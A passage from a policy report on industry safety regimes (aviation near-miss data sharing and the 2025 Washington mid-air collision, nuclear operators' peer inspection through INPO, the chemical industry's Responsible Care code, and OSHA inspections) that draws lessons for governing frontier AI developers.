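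As crashes became rarer, the industry needed other things to study. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. Airlines send it their employees' confidential reports and recordings from their aircraft. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details, looks for patterns and shares the results with members. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 members, including 45 airlines, and held radar data from over 120 million flights.

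Airlines share this data voluntarily in return for tight control over who sees it. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB can request information only about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and review anything the NTSB wants to publish from the information it receives.

### Whether airlines learn from near misses

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested whether US airlines became safer after different kinds of bad experience. Using records from 1990 to 2007, they statistically compared each airline with its own past, which avoids one form of the selection effect.

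Researchers found that airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own or at another airline. They also found improvement after near misses, but only when the serious danger had been obvious. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on learning from near misses, because people can easily take an event that ends well as proof that the safeguards work.

The study can't show why the airlines improved. Managers may have learned from an accident, or FAA inspectors may have insisted on changes afterwards. Accidents are also so rare that a better year will often follow a bad one by chance. The data ends in the year ASIAS began, so the study does not cover that programme, which the industry built to find less obvious dangers.

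### What the law requires and what it leaves open

| Activity | Legal duty | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Crash investigation | Operators must report crashes and preserve evidence; the Department of Transportation must answer recommendations | Carrying out the recommendations |
| NASA's reporting system | The FAA must not use reports in enforcement | Sending a report |
| Control towers | Controllers must report aircraft that come too close | Sending further confidential reports |
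| Pooled data | Airliners must carry flight recorders | Sharing the data and adopting the safety team's measures |

The voluntary activities depend heavily on the legal duties. Pilots value NASA's date-stamped strip because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences, and an airline that ignores a serious hazard knows the FAA can ground its planes. Where no regulator has such powers, as with most AI development, a promise not to punish is a much weaker incentive, although protection from lawsuits might partly replace it.

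### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, was about to land at Reagan National with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying along the Potomac River for its pilot's annual evaluation. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport at 8:48 p.m., and all 67 people died.

The FAA's helicopter route passed under the landing path to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane, and the gap was smaller farther from the bank. That night one controller was handling both planes and helicopters. The two crews were on different radio frequencies, so neither could hear what the other told the tower. The helicopter crew had permission to avoid the jet by sight and was flying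 above the route's maximum height. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blames the FAA for where it put the route and for failing to review it or act on earlier recommendations. The NTSB also blames the system's reliance on pilots seeing one another, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower team and the Army.

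### Warnings in the data

After the crash, ASIAS searched its records for encounters between commercial planes and helicopters near the airport. It found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day. In 85 of those cases, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

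Most of the 15,214 were probably not near misses. Position data does not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear, which was routine at this airport. But people had also reported close calls through several separate systems:

| Source | Reporting | Period | Reports of close calls between planes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | Voluntary | 2020–2024 | 85 |
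| Controllers' confidential reports | Voluntary | 2011–2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' official reports | Compulsory | 2013–2024 | 90 |
| NASA's system | Voluntary | 1988–2024 | 33 |

The compulsory system produced about eight reports a year, while airline pilots voluntarily sent in about 18. Close passes happened every day, so controllers may not have considered them reportable. The reports were few but could still be precise. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA that a helicopter about 300 feet below had set off an automatic alert during landing. The tower had given no warning. The pilot asked for better separation between landing planes and the helicopters flying along the river.

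Several organisations each had part of the evidence, and the NTSB asked them what they had noticed. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter there, and neither had the pilots' or controllers' unions. The FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter, and nobody routinely combined the position data.

ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges, but it had poor coverage of the area closest to the runways. Airliners carry a system that announces nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells pilots to climb or descend, but it doesn't give those instructions below 900 feet. About half the commercial planes using the airport did not record the traffic announcements for later analysis. The programme could therefore detect very little at the height where the collision happened.

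The Army was largely outside the arrangement. Pentagon policy required it to monitor flight data from its aircraft, but an Army official testified that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to fund the monitoring. Only the Army could read its near-miss database, which contained no reports from the area.

Better data would not have solved everything, because a working group had already recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route after a near miss at the same spot in 2013. Versprille (2026) reports in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision* that the FAA declined. The Air Current reported that the FAA also could not show that it had carried out its own required annual reviews of the route charts.

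The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the deaths. On 11 March 2025, five weeks into the investigation, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that part of the route whenever planes were using the runway. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from the charts. Much like the airlines in the study by Madsen and colleagues, the FAA acted after an accident on a danger it had tolerated after a near miss.

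### Collision warnings and the limits of voluntary adoption

The longest-running dispute is about a technology called ADS-B. An aircraft with *ADS-B Out* broadcasts its position, and one with *ADS-B In* receives these broadcasts, so its pilots can see nearby traffic on a screen. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020 but has never required ADS-B In.

The NTSB objected to this plan as early as February 2008, when it told the FAA that ADS-B In would improve safety immediately. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at crowded airports by 2020. An industry committee finished a technical standard for the equipment in 2014. Congress repealed its order in 2018, before the FAA had issued any rule.

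In 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In on all commuter and charter aircraft. The FAA agreed that such systems improve safety but preferred to encourage voluntary adoption, since a rule could take years. In 2023 it decided that its existing requirements were adequate, and it repeated that position in November 2024, 12 weeks before the mid-air collision near Reagan National Airport (DCA). NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy counted 17 recommendations since 2006 to require ADS-B In, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

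ADS-B is a useful comparison because the FAA required ADS-B Out but left ADS-B In optional. Most planes now have ADS-B Out, while far fewer airliners have ADS-B In, even though ADS-B In directly helps the aircraft that carries it and ADS-B Out mainly helps others. Cost explains much of the gap. Private pilots often use a cheap portable receiver with a tablet, and some airlines have bought ADS-B In for newer planes, but fitting a screen and audible alerts into an older airliner's cockpit is expensive. Most airlines have not paid for ADS-B In, despite a published standard and repeated expert advice.

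The NTSB (2026) simulated the warnings the jet's crew would have heard with ADS-B In and found that the first would have come 59 seconds before impact and the next 35 seconds before. Homendy has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried the equipment. The board was more cautious in its formal conclusion, listing the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. A simulation can't show what the pilots would have done with the extra time, but 59 seconds is long enough to look for the helicopter, question the tower or abandon the landing.

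### The NTSB's dispute with Congress

The board adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It addressed 33 of the recommendations to the FAA, eight to the Army and most of the rest to other parts of the Defense and Transportation departments. In one, it asked RTCA, a private body that writes aviation standards, to finish the specification for a new helicopter collision-avoidance system. The FAA needs that specification before it can certify the equipment, so a compulsory rule would depend on a private standard, much as Europe's AI Act does.

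Congress was considering two bills. In December 2025, the Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The Republic reported that the bill fell one vote short in the House in February. House leaders instead offered the broader ALERT Act, which they presented as a response to all 50 recommendations.

The NTSB disagreed publicly. In a letter to the House committees on 26 February, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote that they could not support the bill because it addressed only a few recommendations and many of its main provisions fell short. In particular, it did not require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out.

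The committees rewrote the bill with the NTSB's technical help. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), issued in March, the NTSB accepted that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried out the required actions. The House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April, according to CBS News. The NTSB could not vote on the bill or block it, but its objection influenced lawmakers because they had claimed to be following its advice.

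In May, the FAA told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations made to it and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. It promised to begin writing a rule on ADS-B In but set no deadline, noting that Congress might decide the timetable. In July, with the two bills still unreconciled, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps.

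Negotiators from both chambers of Congress announced a final text of the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026, after months of argument over military aircraft. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the bill would require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already required. The military could no longer switch off its broadcasts on routine or training flights, and the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide. Congressional leaders expected to attach the text to a year-end package, and it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Aircraft owners would have until the end of 2031 to comply, almost 24 years after the NTSB first told the FAA that leaving out ADS-B In was a mistake.

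## How nuclear plant operators police one another

In September 1977 a relief valve in the cooling system of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened and failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power. After about 20 minutes someone noticed the open valve and blocked the leak.

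Eighteen months later a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor had been running at nearly full power, and they took more than two hours to stop the leak. About half the core melted. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company in early 1978 to warn its other customers about the mistake at Davis-Besse, but it had not.

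The operator of Three Mile Island later filed a $4 billion claim against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, for failing to pass on the lesson. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the NRC rejected the claim, replying that it did not guarantee to nuclear companies that their own designs and procedures were adequate. Operators therefore had good reason to set up their own system for warning one another.

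### What the inquiry recommended

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter appointed, called in October 1979 for strict government standards, but added that a plant could comply with regulations and still be unsafe. It also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations. It wanted someone to gather and analyse operating experience from every plant, and companies to make any necessary changes by realistic deadlines.

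The utilities had just created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit, and the commission suggested it for the job. Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial US reactor has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO is a self-regulatory body, but it has always worked alongside a regulator with the power to close plants, so its record can't show how well self-regulation would work alone.

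### Inspection by people who run other plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) described its methods in a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. INPO has 22 member companies, whose dues provide most of its $110 million budget. About 70 of its 375 staff are on loan, mostly from US utilities, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its inspection teams therefore include people who do the same jobs at other plants.

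Teams visit each plant about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 people examine maintenance, training and management and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. A smaller team visits between full reviews. INPO rates each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin).

INPO keeps its ratings and reports from the public because it believes plant staff would otherwise be less frank. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes giving each rating privately to the company's chief executive. But *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, describes an annual conference where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives one another's ratings, with the companies' names. An executive could ignore a bad report more easily in private than in front of peers whose own businesses depended on that plant staying safe.

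Bad results also raise what a company pays for insurance, because INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. If a company ignores INPO's criticism, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but it warned that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that wants to keep running a reactor has little choice.

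### How a warning now reaches other plants

Members must also report failures to INPO. For the most urgent events, a plant sends a first report within six working days. INPO's analysts look for causes that could affect other plants and send out what they learn. INPO calls compliance with its formal recommendations "mandatory", although the obligation comes from membership, not law. Inspectors check on their next visit whether the plant has acted on them.

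By 2007, US plants were sending in more than 2,000 reports a year. After one plant reported damage inside a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, other plants could inspect their generators before they failed. In another case, inspectors checking whether a plant had followed an earlier recommendation found a transformer that was likely to fail catastrophically.

INPO's follow-up is stronger than the NTSB's in aviation, because the NTSB can only publish its opinion of replies to its recommendations. But outsiders cannot check much of INPO's work, whereas anyone can read an NTSB report.

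### The record since 1980

INPO's figures show a large improvement:

| Measure | Around 1980 | 2006–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of full output the typical plant could deliver | 63% | 91% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical plant, per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | 0 |
| Staff accidents per 200,000 hours worked | 2.1 | About 0.2 |

Workers' total radiation dose also fell to about a seventh of its 1980s level. By the end of 2024, the output figure was above 93 percent. In the NRC's assessments for 2025, five reactors were in the second of five performance categories and none was lower.

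The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote in 2007 that it did not take credit for the industry's success. INPO's contribution is hard to estimate, partly because every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also changed over the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and tougher enforcement after the 1979 accident, and the NRC's ten-year review found that both the agency and the industry had changed substantially.

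Plants also had a commercial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model is useful evidence that INPO helped with reliability, but weaker evidence about safety measures with no commercial benefit.

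INPO can point to problems that eased after it stepped in. For example, shutdowns from generator faults rose from about two a year to about five, so INPO began special inspections in 2004, and by 2007 the trend had stabilised. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because INPO steps in when the numbers are unusually bad, and numbers this small often fall back by chance.

Outsiders also struggle to check INPO's more recent claims. By 2030, INPO aims to halve the number of events that could lead to something more serious. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but INPO does not publish the plant-by-plant data needed to check.

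INPO probably contributed a good deal to safety, especially by spreading lessons and putting pressure on weak managers, but nobody has separated its effect from the NRC's. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Why the operators put up with it

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain why self-regulation worked in the nuclear industry when many people expected it to fail. One reason is that the public doesn't distinguish much between one company's reactors and another's, so an accident at a badly run plant threatens the well-run ones too. The Fukushima accident in 2011 stalled plans for new American reactors and led Germany to close all of its reactors.

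If the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all the other reactor owners to help pay. A well-run utility therefore has a financial reason to spend money and staff time improving a badly run one.

The other part of Rees's explanation is that the NRC backs INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave the company's board a pressing reason to act when INPO then brought its criticism to them. The company's two most senior executives left the next year.

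The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) must make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns of any reportable breach of federal rules that a plant does not report itself. A manager who refuses to fix such a problem therefore can't count on INPO to keep it from the NRC.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have relied on emergency cooling to prevent another meltdown.

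The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO was inspecting every plant about every two years. INPO keeps Davis-Besse's ratings confidential, but in 2007 it wrote that no plant had received a 5, the lowest rating, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse was never in that category while the hole was growing. The NRC did no better; it regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and so asked fewer questions.

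The plant had shown signs of trouble. Rust particles kept clogging its air monitor filters, which staff replaced every other day without finding the source of the rust.

Unlike in 1977, a warning from another plant reached the operator. In 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in similar nozzles, and the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the company's plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers found the hole during the inspection that followed. The NRC could have insisted on an earlier inspection but gave way, partly because of the cost to the company.

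Once the danger was known, INPO told every US plant to discuss the Davis-Besse case with its managers, assess its own attitude to safety and investigate any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. By 2007 every plant had carried out the recommendations. The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years and later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

Davis-Besse shows a limit of Rees's account. Shared risk gives operators a strong motive to deal with a plant they know is dangerous, but it does not help them notice the danger. A plant that runs smoothly can look safe to peers who judge it partly by how reliably it runs. This matters now because the NRC plans to cut inspections, and Nieh has justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

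### Start-ups that have not joined

Several new reactor companies, some with founders from Silicon Valley, are hesitant to work with INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the others said they might join or did not say whether they would. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how it would oversee small commercial reactors. Later in 2026, TerraPower, which was not in the pilot, became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO itself (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

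Most of these companies have not joined INPO, even though they share the industry's reputation as much as the old utilities do. Many are years from producing power, so they do not yet need an operating plant's insurance. They also compete with one another to sell their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

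### Could AI companies do the same?

People have tried to copy INPO before. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil companies created a safety centre the following year, but they put it inside their main lobbying group. INPO avoids lobbying for nuclear power because it thinks this would damage its credibility.

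Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It has fewer leading developers than the nuclear industry has operators, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. A disaster at one company would probably expose all of them to public anger and new laws. Google has already proposed an industry-backed standards organisation for AI.

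AI developers compete with one another much more directly than the utilities did when they founded INPO. Most of those utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so their customers could not switch to another company. After a serious failure at one AI developer, many of its customers could switch to a rival within days. The rival would share some of the damage to the industry's reputation but might still gain overall.

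Some US utilities now compete for customers but still exchange safety information through INPO, while keeping power-market data to themselves. They can separate the two fairly easily because knowing how to maintain a pump rarely helps a utility win customers. But an AI developer that explains why a model evaded its controls may have to reveal how it trained the model, which is often a valuable secret. Engineers visiting from a rival would learn even more. A permanent staff with no ties to any developer could reduce this problem, but would lack some of the current expertise that INPO gets from employees borrowed from utilities.

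AI developers also lack the financial ties that nuclear plant operators have. No law makes them pay for one another's accidents, and they don't jointly own an insurer that bases its prices on inspection reports. They could create such an insurer by contract, though the most careless company would have the least reason to sign.

The largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is the regulator. A US nuclear operator needs a licence from the NRC, which can close a plant if pressure from other operators fails to fix its problems. No US agency licenses frontier AI models. An AI version of INPO could expel a developer for ignoring its inspectors, but the developer could keep selling the same model.

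## Voluntary codes and compulsory inspections in chemical plants and workplaces

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies learned, as nuclear operators had from Three Mile Island, that one company's accident can damage them all. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code of conduct, Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989.

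INPO had no non-members to compare with its members, but most chemical companies did not join Responsible Care. Federal law also required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions and serious accidents, so outsiders could check whether the code made a difference.

### What members promised

The association made the code a condition of membership. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Like the main AI standards, it covered how a company should organise itself but set no required level of safety. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members had to keep reducing waste but chose their own targets, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

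Members graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled anyone, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question.

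### Members' pollution

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, sent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

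The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers. This reverses the usual selection effect, perhaps because a company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label. Simply comparing pollution levels would therefore have been unfair to the code, so King and Lenox compared how fast companies improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with its own past, but few companies had joined or left during the period, so this test had little data to draw on. Neither method showed any benefit from membership.

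The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could truthfully have presented this as progress under Responsible Care. But members were improving no faster than they had before the code, while non-members were improving faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but that makes the code look worse when members are compared with non-members.

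Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem more directly, using 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. A company joins with all its plants, but each plant has its own pollution level. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the scheme, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The study used such differences to separate the effect of membership from differences in the kinds of plants that members and non-members tend to own.

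They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reported a rise of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis and no clear change in others. The evidence that the code failed to cut pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

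### Members' accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator.

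Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. To estimate what would have happened without the code, the researchers used a separate law that forced companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that mostly released those pollutants had to clean up anyway, so the code's promises on pollution cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. The researchers argue that the mix of pollutants does not directly affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes. That could be wrong if companies with more of these pollutants also run more dangerous plants, although the analysis adjusts for plant size, past inspections and how polluting each plant was.

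On this method, Responsible Care cut accidents by 69 percent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research, give the estimates behind the percentage:

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Estimate without the code | Estimate with the code |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of related safety rules | 6.70 | 0.95 |

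The second row covers a subset of the accidents in the first, so its rate can't be higher, but its estimated rate without the code is. The first row also implies that, without the code, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. Both results are statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the effect on fatal accidents doesn't meet even that standard.

A second method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program, estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Given how many accidents members actually had, that is a cut of about 30 percent, which is easier to believe. Matching can miss differences that don't appear in the data, but both methods found a reduction. Responsible Care probably prevented accidents in its early years, but the number is unknown.

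### Why the code worked on one and not the other

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to companies having stronger reasons to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. A serious accident can bring lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost production, and managers can often prevent one by paying closer attention. The code required chief executives to sign a safety report and attend regular meetings with their peers, where the leading companies pressed the laggards. Workers also had reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often meant buying new equipment, and the law did not yet restrict some of the chemicals, so a company that spent the money might get nothing back.

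The code may also have protected members' reputations whether or not they improved. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that after the industry set up Responsible Care, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox had warned of a "smoke screen", in which a shared label makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. On this view, a company could join, face less public pressure and do less about its emissions.

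### What outside auditors added

In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by accredited outside auditors to replace members' grading of themselves. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass a first audit and had to renew the certificate every three years. Auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that each company had a working management system, much as auditors do for ISO/IEC 42001.

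Third-party certification made no measurable difference to pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' emissions with those of non-members, before and after certification was introduced. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, however, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

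One reason may be that the code had less left to change. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the pollution study, cites an estimate that the law required 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Supporters of a mixed approach recommend a similar sequence for AI, with voluntary trials first and legislation later, although the figures don't show whether legislators copied the code. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership itself was no longer associated with significantly fewer accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

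### Inspections by lottery

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, but a regulator can pick workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not inspected.

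Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The injury estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

The researchers also did not have the full list from which the regulator drew names by lottery, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor, reviewing the study, rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. It was satisfied that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

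A larger federal study did have the full list. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, summarizes it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA entered 13,251 dangerous workplaces in a lottery for inspection. Inspected workplaces had 4 percent fewer injuries that kept someone off work in the year of the inspection and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the draw were later inspected anyway, which would have reduced the measured difference.

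*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection under the same federal programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.8 injuries over four years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,250 per injury prevented, depending on the estimate, not counting what employers paid to fix the hazards. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect.

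Both designs miss part of the effect of inspection. A workplace that wasn't drawn for inspection still knew that an inspector might come next year, and it had the same legal duties as the workplaces that were drawn. The studies therefore measure the effect of one more visit within an existing system of enforcement. They can't show how many injuries there would be without any inspectors or rules.

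### Publishing the names of violators

OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of the workplaces they were responsible for in 2016, so most employers had little reason to expect a visit. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a large fine. OSHA did not announce the threshold, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest.

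Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appeared in a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards at workplaces near each. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and serious accidents also fell. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A 2017 draft of the paper put the number at no fewer than 40, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even the effect of 40 inspections is large for one press release.

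The effect appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson explains that workers used the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers acted first to avoid such demands. Customers may also matter. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy cites a flavouring manufacturer that Starbucks dropped a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared press releases more than fines.

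The neighbouring workplaces improved voluntarily, in the sense that nobody ordered them to. But OSHA could publish the violations only because its inspectors had a right to enter the building and check it against written rules.

### Companies that chose certification

The best result for voluntary standards comes from another process standard, OHSAS 18001, an international specification for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked private records from some of the world's largest certifiers for 1995 to 2016 to government data on injuries at American workplaces.

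Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent, beyond the difference that existed before certification.

That is at least twice the effect of an inspection in the lottery studies, and supporters of voluntary standards can fairly cite it, but it rests on a weaker comparison. A company may seek a certificate just when a new manager decides to take safety seriously, and that manager might have reduced injuries without the certificate. Matching on past records cannot rule this out, but a lottery can.

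The result also applies to companies that wanted the certificate. Responsible Care imposed certification on all its members at once, including those that would never have asked for it, and no improvement was found. A standard may well help a willing company become safer but do very little for a reluctant one, whereas inspections cover both.

### Which voluntary programmes did better

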